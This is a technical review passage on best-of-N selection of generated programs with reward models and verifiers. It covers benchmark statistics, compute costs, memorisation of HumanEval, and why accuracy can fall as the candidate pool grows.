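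With the 7B reward model, Mistral's score nearly doubled and Llama solved 21 more problems than it did with greedy decoding. Qwen did not improve, solving 149 of the 164 HumanEval problems with the 7B reward model and 150 with greedy decoding. The 32B reward model did better than the 7B one with the two weaker generators, Mistral and Llama. With Qwen, it solved three fewer problems than greedy decoding on HumanEval and the same number on HumanEval+.

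### How much of the gap a selector closes

Pass@1 alone makes it hard to compare selectors across generators, because the room for improvement differs so much. A more comparable figure is the share of the gap between a random pick and a perfect selector that the reward model closes:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{average}}{\text{oracle} - \text{average}}.$$

On HumanEval, picking at random from Mistral's 64 candidate programs gives a pass@1 of 37.1%, selecting with the 7B reward model gives 71.3%, and a perfect selector would give 87.2%. The reward model therefore closes (71.3 − 37.1)/(87.2 − 37.1), or 68%, of the gap between random and perfect selection. The same formula works for greedy decoding if its score replaces the 71.3, although the greedy program is not one of the 64 candidates.

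| Benchmark and generator | Greedy decoding | 7B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral-7B | −1% | 68% | 76% |
| HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 62% | 74% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| HumanEval+, Mistral-7B | 1% | 65% | 72% |
| HumanEval+, Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 55% | 69% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 38% | 34% | 38% |

For Qwen, whether the 7B reward model appears to help depends on the baseline. A random candidate is correct for 141 problems on average, the reward model's choice for 149, and the greedy program for 150. The reward model therefore scores 4.9 points above the average candidate but 0.6 points below greedy decoding. A user deciding whether to generate 64 samples instead of one needs the comparison with greedy decoding. Zeng and colleagues also use this baseline, calling a reward model effective only if it beats greedy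 decoding. The choice of baseline matters much less for Mistral, whose greedy and average scores are almost the same.

The shares for Qwen are also less certain than those for the other two, because its gap on HumanEval is only 20 problems. One problem changes the share by five percentage points, so the difference between 40% and 30% is two problems.

Zeng and colleagues report that the 32B reward model improves on greedy decoding by an average of 10.7 points for Llama and 4.7 for Qwen across nine benchmark scores. In their table, that model doesn't reach those averages at any of the three pool sizes. With N fixed at 64, its gains are 8.9 and 4.0 points. The reported averages match the result of taking the best score on each benchmark from either reward model at any pool size, but a user has to choose the reward model and N before seeing any test results.

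### Reading small differences on 164 problems

One HumanEval problem is worth 0.61 of a percentage point. The 164 problems are also only a small sample of the short Python tasks that somebody might have written, and another 164 would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating benchmark questions in this way, as draws from a larger population, and reporting a standard error. For a score p on n problems, it is

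$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a HumanEval score of 90%, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.6 points in each direction. If two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of their difference would be √2 times as large, and they would have to differ by about 6.5 points, or 11 problems, to be significant at the 5% level.

A selector and greedy decoding answer the same problems, though, and the hard ones tend to defeat both. A paired test takes advantage of this by looking only at the problems where one method succeeded and the other failed. Let b be the number that only the selector solved and c the number that only greedy decoding solved. If the two methods were equally good, each of these b + c problems would be like the toss of a fair coin, and

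$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would rarely exceed 1.96 in either direction. This approximation to the sign test works well when b + c is large. For small numbers, the coin-toss probabilities are easy to compute exactly. Five wins and no losses happen by chance 6.25% of the time, counting both directions, and six wins and no losses 3.1% of the time. With one program per problem, a selector therefore cannot beat greedy decoding significantly on HumanEval unless it solves at least six more problems, a lead of 3.7 points. If it also loses some problems that greedy decoding solved, it needs a larger lead.

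When pass@1 is near 90%, a paired test is most useful for leads of about 4 to 6.5 points, because smaller leads are inconclusive even with pairing and larger ones are significant without it.

Llama's lead of 21 problems is significant by any of these tests. Even if reward-based selection had solved all 51 problems that greedy decoding missed and lost 30 others, z would be 2.3. Qwen's deficit of one problem is too small to show which method is better. Pairing matters for Qwen's result on MBPP, where selection with the 7B reward model raised the score from 82.8% to 87.6%, or from 313 to 331 of 378 problems. This gain just misses significance without pairing, but with pairing it is significant if the two methods' results differed on no more than about 84 problems, which the totals alone cannot show.

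Jiang and colleagues compared their voting rules with another paired method, the bootstrap. They resampled the benchmark's problems with replacement 10,000 times, each time recomputing the difference between two rules on the same sample. If the differences fall on both sides of zero often enough, the data do not show which rule is better.

### Luck in the candidates

HumanEval scores also vary because a generator writes different programs each time it answers the same 164 problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and calls the variation from the choice of problems data noise. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Choi and Li measured prediction noise by running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval 16 times, with one sample per problem. The scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

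Wang found that, in paired comparisons of models, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. Unlike data noise, it shrinks when evaluators average over repeated answers. On HumanEval, for two typical models that score around 50%, Wang gives these smallest significant differences:

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
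| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

A selected score can benefit from averaging too, since a fresh pool of 64 candidates might contain a different set of tempting mistakes. Repeating the whole experiment many times would be expensive. *V-STaR* introduced a cheaper method, which works like the pass@k estimator. The evaluator draws a larger pool of n candidates, scores each once, and computes how often the selector would have succeeded across all possible subsets of N. If the candidates are in order from the highest score to the lowest, and αᵢ is 1 when the i-th is correct and 0 when it is not, the estimate for one problem is

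$$\text{best-of-}N = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{n-N+1}\binom{n-i}{N-1}\,\alpha_i.$$

The candidate with the i-th highest score is selected from a subset of N when the other N − 1 members all rank below it, which can happen in $\binom{n-i}{N-1}$ ways. Suppose the selector chooses between two candidates at a time from a pool of four, which in descending order of score are wrong, right, right and wrong. Of the six possible pairs, the first candidate is selected from three, the second from two and the third from one. The second and third are the correct ones, so the estimate is 3/6, or 50%. The formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score.

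### What a selected program costs

The pass@1 of a selected program looks like any other pass@1, but producing it takes N samples and N scorings. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Ignoring the prompt, generating 64 candidates with a 7B generator and scoring each with a 7B reward model therefore takes about 128 times as much arithmetic as generating one program with the same generator.

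The waiting time grows less than this, because a computer can generate many candidates at once and a reward model scores a finished program in a single pass. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model scored about 64 HumanEval programs per second on one graphics card, so a pool of 64 took about a second.

A fair comparison between reward-based selection and alternatives such as a larger generator gives each the same budget. Zeng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 92.1% on HumanEval with one program per problem, while the 7B version scores 89.6% when a 32B reward model chooses among 64 candidates. The 32B generator, again with one program per problem, also does better on the other eight scores in the table, although the selection system uses around 78 times as much arithmetic. A machine with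 enough memory for the 32B reward model could probably run the 32B generator instead.

Even with its large gain, Llama scores below the model that AceCodeRM-7B was trained from. That model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, scores 91.5% on HumanEval with greedy decoding, while using AceCodeRM-7B to choose among Llama's 64 candidates gives 81.7%. Having Qwen write the program would have taken less compute and scored higher, and the same is true for eight of the nine scores. Part of the gain that selection gives a weak generator comes from knowledge the reward model's backbone already had. This matters less when the user has a reason to keep the generator, such as its fine-tuning for an unusual library.

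Equal budgets also change the results for other techniques. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ways of improving the quality of generated code, giving each 4, 8 or 16 model calls. The baseline drew several programs and kept the one ranked best by static analysis, which inspects code without running it. On qualities that the ranker did not optimise, this baseline matched or beat planning, self-refinement and a reviewer agent in nearly every comparison, so much of the gain those techniques had shown over a single program came from the larger budget. Kadam also reviewed 628 studies and found that few had matched compute or reported variance.

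A selected score is hard to interpret unless the report also states:

- the number of candidates, the temperature and any other sampling settings;
- the scorer, including its size, its backbone, its training data and whether it sees any test results;
- the greedy, average and oracle scores for the same generator and prompt;
- the version of the benchmark and the result for each problem, so that others can run a paired test.

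### Small reward models and a text vote

Orlanski and colleagues trained outcome reward models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on contest problems and on programs that solve grade-school mathematics questions. They tested these models on HumanEval and MBPP, which were not part of the training data. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 128 candidates per problem at temperature 1.0, and the researchers calculated best-of-64 scores with the subset formula. For comparison, they also took a majority vote on the text of the programs after standardising the layout with an automatic formatter.

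| Selector | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on formatted text | 84.2% | 66.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.5B reward model | 79.3% | 66.0% | 5.3% |
| 1.5B reward model | 81.4% | 69.7% | 6.3% |
| All the benchmark's tests | 96.0% | 90.0% | 20.7% |

The text vote beat both reward models on HumanEval and lost to both on CodeContests, a set of contest problems. The number of duplicates explains much of this difference. On HumanEval, the 128 candidates for a problem included about 101 distinct texts on average, so some short functions appeared more than once, and those were usually right. On CodeContests, about 127 of the 128 texts were distinct, so the vote was close to a random pick.

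Orlanski and colleagues give no greedy score. Zeng and colleagues measured greedy scores of 91.5% on HumanEval and 86.0% on HumanEval+ for the same generator, both higher than the vote or either reward model achieved. The two groups' prompts and settings may differ, but these results are no evidence that a small reward model trained on other kinds of problems improves on greedy decoding here. Size and training data both seem to matter. In *Scoring Verifiers* (2025), AceCodeRM-32B was the best reward model at ranking HumanEval+ programs of varying quality, although the best general language models did better on most measures.

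### µCODE

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, combined a learned verifier with feedback from running the code. In each turn of their system, µCODE, the generator writes five candidates at temperature 0.7, and the system picks one and runs it on a few public tests. If it fails, the generator receives the outcome and tries again, for up to three turns in total. Separate private tests then grade the last program.

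Training alternates between the generator and the verifier. The generator attempts each problem, the verifier learns to tell correct attempts from wrong ones, and the generator then learns to imitate the program the verifier scored highest. The researchers started from Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and trained on the 374 problems in MBPP's training set, so HumanEval tests whether the verifier works on problems from another source.

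They also ran the trained generator with four ways of picking the program in each turn. "Both" means the system prefers programs that pass the public tests and uses the verifier to break ties.

| Generator and benchmark | Greedy | Random | Verifier | Public tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MBPP | 37.9% | 37.9% | 45.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| 1B, HumanEval | 35.4% | 31.5% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.7% |
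| 8B, MBPP | 62.3% | 60.5% | 64.3% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| 8B, HumanEval | 57.9% | 59.1% | 60.4% | 59.1% | 62.2% |

Jain and colleagues report a gain of up to 12.8 points over greedy decoding, for the 1B generator on MBPP with both public tests and the verifier as selectors. Most of that gain does not depend on the verifier, since the public tests alone gave 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the verifier alone.

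On HumanEval, selecting with the verifier alone did not improve on the 1B generator's greedy score, but it beat the 8B generator's by 2.5 points, or about four problems. With the original 1B Llama model as the generator, it scored 27.0%, below the 29.3% from greedy decoding. It beat a random pick in every case, the same pattern as with Qwen and AceCodeRM. The verifier still helps when public tests are available, because several candidates may pass them all. Compared with using the public tests alone, adding the verifier raised the HumanEval score by 2.7 points with the 1B generator and 3.1 with the 8B one.

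Greedy decoding also ran for up to three turns here, but it generated one program per turn instead of five. Selection therefore used up to 15 programs per problem, compared with up to three for greedy decoding.

### V-STaR

An earlier paper, *V-STaR* (2024), trained a verifier on MBPP and used it to choose programs for HumanEval. Self-improvement methods at the time usually had a model solve training problems, kept the correct solutions and trained the model on them. *V-STaR* also keeps the wrong solutions and uses them to train the verifier. In the code experiments, CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters generated 16 programs per training problem in each of three rounds, with a better generator each round.

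The verifier is itself a language model, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a correct program y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^{+}) - \hat r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G(y \mid x)}.$$

V is the probability that the verifier gives the program, G is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β controls how far training may move the verifier from that model. The loss has the same form as AceCodeRM's, but the verifier has no added layer that outputs a score. At selection time, the system ranks candidates by V(y | x). This is close to the old method of ranking programs by their likelihood, except that training has made correct programs more likely and wrong ones less likely.

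The training makes the verifier worse at generating solutions. On grade-school mathematics, this happened after a small number of updates, while the verifier quickly got better at choosing among other solutions.

With best-of-64 selection from 128 candidates, *V-STaR* beat earlier self-improvement and verifier methods by 4 to 12 points on code. On HumanEval, the 7B version came close to the 48% that CodeLlama 34B scored without selection. In a variant on MBPP, the generator averaged 46.3%, and selecting with the verifier raised this to 53.2%. The generators' pass@1 figures in these experiments are averages over samples, not greedy scores, and a gain over the average can disappear against a greedy baseline, as the Qwen results show.

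### HumanEval in 2026

*Vibe Coding*, a review published in August 2026, reports that frontier models score at least 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP. It attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets, such as unclear descriptions or wrong tests, rather than to the models. At 95%, a model fails eight HumanEval problems. For a statistically significant gain over greedy decoding, a selector would have to solve at least six of those eight without losing any of the other 156, and some of the eight may have no solution that passes the tests. HumanEval can therefore hardly show a benefit from selection with such a model, though it can still show harm.

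Memorisation is a separate concern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested whether four public base models (language models not yet trained to be assistants) could recite benchmark problems. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other problems from the benchmark, in order, with their official solutions. One reproduced the original's misspelling of "example". The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced the full description and the full reference solution, neither of which was in the prompt.

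| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low leakage figures for HumanEval+ don't rule out memorization. HumanEval+ has almost the same problem descriptions as HumanEval but new reference solutions, so a model that reproduces the original solution isn't counted as having leaked the HumanEval+ version, though it may still pass the tests with the memorized solution.

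The researchers also recalculated each score with every leaked problem marked wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, and MiMo's from 98.8% to 25.8%. These are lower bounds, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

Memorisation could distort a test of selection in two ways. If the generator has memorised the official solution, greedy decoding will tend to reproduce it, while high-temperature sampling introduces changes, so greedy decoding would look better than it would on new problems. If the reward model's backbone has memorised the solution, the reward model might give familiar text a high score whether or not the program works, and selection would look better than it should. None of these experiments measures either effect.

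Kadam's results are consistent with the first. For the two models best at writing a correct program in one attempt, almost every technique lowered pass@1 on HumanEval+, in one case by 9.9 points. On contest problems published after all the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness significantly. Kadam thinks HumanEval+ is probably contaminated and concludes that much of the loss is specific to that benchmark.

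### Where gains remain

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained nothing on HumanEval but gained on all of Zeng and colleagues' harder benchmarks. The table shows its scores with 64 candidates, using the completion version of BigCodeBench. The last two columns give the shares of the gap between average and oracle scores that greedy decoding and the 7B reward model recover.

| Benchmark | Greedy | Average | Selected, 7B | Selected, 32B | Oracle | Greedy share | 7B share |
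|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.5% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 89.6% | 98.2% | 45% | 40% |
| MBPP | 82.8% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 97.4% | 25% | 50% |
| MBPP+ | 71.4% | 65.6% | 73.8% | 75.1% | 90.7% | 23% | 33% |
| BigCodeBench, full | 49.5% | 45.3% | 52.9% | 55.0% | 80.9% | 12% | 21% |
| BigCodeBench, Hard | 19.6% | 18.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% | 62.8% | 2% | 13% |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.2% | 31.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 57.4% | 9% | 32% |

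On every harder benchmark except MBPP, the 7B reward model recovers a smaller share of the gap than it does on HumanEval. It beats greedy decoding on the harder benchmarks because the gap is wider and greedy decoding recovers much less of it. On LiveCodeBench, where the generator often fails on its first attempt but succeeds on another, selection added 5.9 points with the 7B reward model and 10.3 with the 32B one.

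Reward-based selection does not always improve scores on hard benchmarks. On the Hard subset of BigCodeBench's instruction version, Llama scored 13.5% both with greedy decoding and with either reward model, although a perfect selector would have reached 48.6%. Gains are also harder to establish with stronger generators. FunPRM's gain with o4-mini on recent contest problems was five problems out of 131, one fewer than the minimum that could be significant in a sign test.

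BigCodeBench scores are still low enough for such tests to be useful with current models. *Vibe Coding* reports that frontier models score around 60% on it, compared with 97% for people. On the Hard completion subset, the 7B Qwen model's candidates included a correct program for 62.8% of problems, but the 32B reward model selected a correct one for 26.4%.

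## How many candidates to sample, and when more make the choice worse

Sampling more candidates makes the pool more likely to include a correct program, so the oracle score rises. It also makes the pool more likely to include a wrong program that the reward model overrates, and best-of-N selection returns whichever candidate the reward model scores highest. If the second effect outweighs the first, pass@1 falls as N grows.

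### A verifier that only accepts or rejects

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each program instead of scoring it. It accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns a random accepted program. If the verifier rejects every candidate, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

On a problem where 30% of samples are correct, 100 samples include 30 correct programs and 70 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 27 of the correct programs and 7 of the wrong ones, so 27 of the 34 accepted programs (79%) are correct. On a harder problem where 1% of samples are correct, 1,000 samples include 10 correct programs and 990 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 9 of the correct programs and 99 of the wrong ones, so only 9 of the 108 accepted programs (8%) are correct.

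Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this kind of selection. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, τ the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the samples are independent, the system returns a correct program with probability

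$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates, and a/s is the chance that an accepted candidate is correct. Only the bracketed term depends on N, and it can't exceed 1.

| N | 30% of samples correct: pool has a correct program | 30% correct: system returns one | 1% of samples correct: pool has a correct program | 1% correct: system returns one |
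|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 4% | 3% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 15% | 7% |
| 64 | 100% | 79% | 47% | 8% |

With 64 samples, the harder problem has a correct program in the pool 47% of the time, but the system returns one only 8% of the time. Sampling more doesn't help, because accepted wrong programs outnumber accepted correct ones 11 to 1 on average, however many programs are sampled. A verifier that accepted 1% of wrong programs instead of 10% would raise the ceiling on the harder problem's success rate from 8% to 48%, whereas one that accepted every correct program would raise it only to 9%.

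A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so average accuracy per sample is a poor guide to how many samples to draw. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition mathematics problems, where 27% of samples are correct on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would include a correct answer 96% of the time. They actually include one 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

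### How a graded score differs

Drawing more samples never lowers the chance of solving a problem if a verifier simply accepts or rejects each program, but it can if a reward model scores them. The selector always picks the highest-scoring program, and a larger pool may include an incorrect one that outscores the correct ones.

Suppose 30% of samples for a problem are correct, and the reward model's scores fall into three bands:

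| Score band | Share of all candidates | Share of the band that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 30% |
| Middle | 28% | 80% |
| Low | 70% | 10% |

The scores are informative overall, since a candidate in the middle band is eight times as likely to be correct as one in the low band. But the few candidates with the very highest scores are mostly wrong. The selector returns a program from the highest band that has any candidates in it. Number the bands from the bottom, and let R_b be the share of candidates in band b or below and q_b the share of band b that is correct. By another of Iyengar's formulas, the chance of returning a correct program is then

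$$P_N = \sum_b \big(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\big)\, q_b .$$

| N | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned program is correct | 30% | 59% | 69% | 66% | 44% | 30% |

With eight candidates, the chance that at least one is in the high band is 15%, so the winner usually comes from the middle. With 64, the chance is 73%, and most programs in that band are wrong. By 256, the selector does no better than a random pick. Using the same scores, a system that chose at random among candidates in the top two bands would level off at 77%.

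If 95% of the high band were correct instead, the curve would climb towards 95% and the graded score would beat the threshold. Iyengar found both patterns in real data. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, taking the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers was 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the same method was about 43% accurate, worse than a single call to a judge. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, taking the patch with the highest score beat every fixed threshold tested for pools of 2 to 16 patches.

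Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, describe the limit at large N in terms of the ROC curve, a standard plot of how a scorer's two acceptance rates change with its threshold. The horizontal axis is the share of wrong answers above the threshold, and the vertical axis is the share of correct ones. A very high threshold accepts almost nothing, which puts it near the origin. If m is the curve's slope there, the accuracy of best-of-N selection approaches

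$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + 1 - p}.$$

In the example above, the high band includes 2% of the correct programs and 2% of the wrong ones, so the slope is 1. The formula then gives 30%, the accuracy of a random pick.

At small N, accuracy depends mostly on the other end of the curve, where the scorer weeds out obviously bad answers. Dorner and colleagues conclude that results at small N generally can't predict results at large N. Two scorers can do equally well with a few samples but differ with more, as happened on a grade-school math question the researchers tested with Qwen3-1.7B. A developer who has measured best-of-4 therefore still has to measure best-of-64.

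### Measured curves

Zeng and colleagues selected programs with AceCodeRM from pools of 16, 32 and 64 candidates:

| Benchmark and generator | 7B, N = 16 | 7B, N = 32 | 7B, N = 64 | 32B, N = 16 | 32B, N = 32 | 32B, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral-7B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.4% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 81.7% | 85.4% |
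| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 90.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| MBPP, Mistral-7B | 59.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 60.6% |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 87.8% |

On HumanEval, Mistral's score was still rising at 64 candidates, while Qwen's barely changed. On MBPP, Llama's score with the 7B reward model fell by 1.9 points between 16 and 64 candidates, although generating the larger pool took four times as much compute.

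That fall is seven problems out of 378, which could be noise. It would be significant by an exact sign test only if the two pools gave different results on nine problems or fewer. But the direction is fairly consistent. Llama's score also fell between 16 and 64 candidates with the 32B reward model, and on MBPP+ it fell with both reward models. These comparisons share problems, so they are not four independent confirmations.

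Most of the gain came from the first 16 candidates. Selecting from 16 candidates with the 7B reward model raised Llama's average across nine benchmark scores 6.8 points above greedy decoding, and the next 48 candidates added 1.6 points. For Qwen, the first 16 added 2.4 points and the next 48 added 0.2.

Wang and colleagues tried a wider range, from 2 to 128 candidates, with PaLM 2 on mathematics and MBPP. Several verifiers tended to become less accurate as the pool grew large. Wang and colleagues think those verifiers gave high scores to some correct solutions but even higher scores to a smaller number of wrong ones, as in the three-band example.

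Researchers had already seen this with chatbots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is usually cited for the finding that quality rises and then falls as a system optimises harder against a learned reward, an effect known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N selection got worse once N passed 16. In that experiment, 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

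Labels based on tests should be less noisy than human preferences, which may be why AceCodeRM's declines are small. But the tests are imperfect too, and a reward model trained on them can learn to give high scores to wrong programs that the tests miss.

### Sampling until the tests pass

Even a verifier that runs the code can limit what extra samples achieve. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let a model keep writing programs until one passed HumanEval's original tests, then graded that program with HumanEval+. Most models wrote 200 programs per problem. A program that passed the original tests but failed HumanEval+ was a false positive. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded fractions down, an error the original tests missed because they used only whole numbers.

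Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first answers. The problem was concentrated in tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems that Stroebl and colleagues analysed, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

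Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result on HumanEval+. Wrong programs passed the original tests 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of the time for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold, because a strong model writes few wrong programs but their errors are harder to catch. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 correct and 18 wrong ones pass, so 15% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, 900 correct and 30 wrong ones pass, so only 3% of the passing programs are wrong.

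Stroebl and colleagues also found that the more attempts a model needed to produce a passing program, the less likely that program was to be correct. Easy problems drop out after a try or two, so the later attempts are nearly all on hard problems, where wrong programs are common, even though the model's attempts at any given problem don't get worse.

They illustrate this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes the tests on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. If the first program to pass comes on the second attempt, it is right 58% of the time, and if it comes on the third, only 42%.

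If wrong code did no more harm than no code, it would still make sense to keep sampling, since each attempt might succeed. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no answer, and a negative value to a false positive. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The best limit varied by model, and at low penalties many more attempts were worthwhile with the Code Llama models.

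A best-of-N system usually returns a program for every problem, however poor the candidates, so it can't avoid this drawback by declining the hard problems. To decline them, it would need a minimum score suited to the generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama models. When both Llamas had the same threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted the stronger one's wrong answers more often than the weaker one's. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

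### Corrected versions of best-of-N

The easiest correction is a smaller N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that plain best-of-N selection with a well-tuned N is optimal when measured by how often its output beats an alternative. More elaborate methods mainly protect against setting N too large.

**Regularised best-of-N** subtracts a penalty for straying from what the generator normally writes. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* describes two versions, introduced by Jinnai and colleagues in 2024. One uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single chosen program, the penalty comes to the negative logarithm of the probability π(y | x) that the generator gives it, so the rule is

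$$y^* = \underset{y_i}{\arg\max}\;\big[R(x,y_i) + \beta \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\big],$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For code, this brings back the drawback of ranking by likelihood, which can favour an empty stub. The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the answers are in a numerical representation of their meaning. Its computing cost grows with the square of N.

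**Soft best-of-N** draws a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores:

$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(x,y_j)}}.$$

With β = 0, the rule picks a candidate at random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. If three candidates score 2.0, 1.5 and 0 and β is 2, it returns them 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. This keeps an overrated program from being chosen every time, but a correct program that deserves its high score can also be passed over. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the rule for finer control over how strongly a system optimizes for the reward.

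*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions and four values of β. No single value was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the improvement was modest.

**Pessimistic selection** limits how far the distribution of returned answers can differ from the generator's own. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduced one such method, InferenceTimePessimism, which uses rejection sampling and is guaranteed not to give worse results as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* offers a simpler rule with a similar guarantee and no rejection sampling.

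InferenceTimePessimism has a guarantee against decline, but Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that it is too conservative, because it treats all unusual answers alike and struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N at a well-chosen N. Block is also an author of the InferenceTimePessimism paper.

Their alternative, **caution**, lowers the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks to the reward model. They take the reward model's internal representation of an answer, T(x, y), and train a small second network, P(x, y), to predict it from typical answers by the generator. The prediction is poor for unusual answers, and the error becomes the penalty:

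$$R_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Yu, Wu and Block tested pools of up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and also tested it on two harder sets. "Peak" is the best accuracy at any N.

| Dataset | Reward only, peak | Reward only, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, peak | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
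|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak by 3.3 points. But on the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked better than combining familiarity with reward. The reward model was making the choices worse there, so these results give little evidence of how much the penalty would help a good reward model.

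Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In an example from Yu, Wu and Block, the penalty favours a short answer that follows the instructions over an overrated one that is long, wrong and missing the required final line. For code, a syntax check could have much of the same effect. The penalty could also lower the score of a correct program that uses an unusual method.

None of these gains was measured on HumanEval, MBPP or another code benchmark, so ordinary best-of-N, with N chosen by measurement, is better supported for selecting programs.

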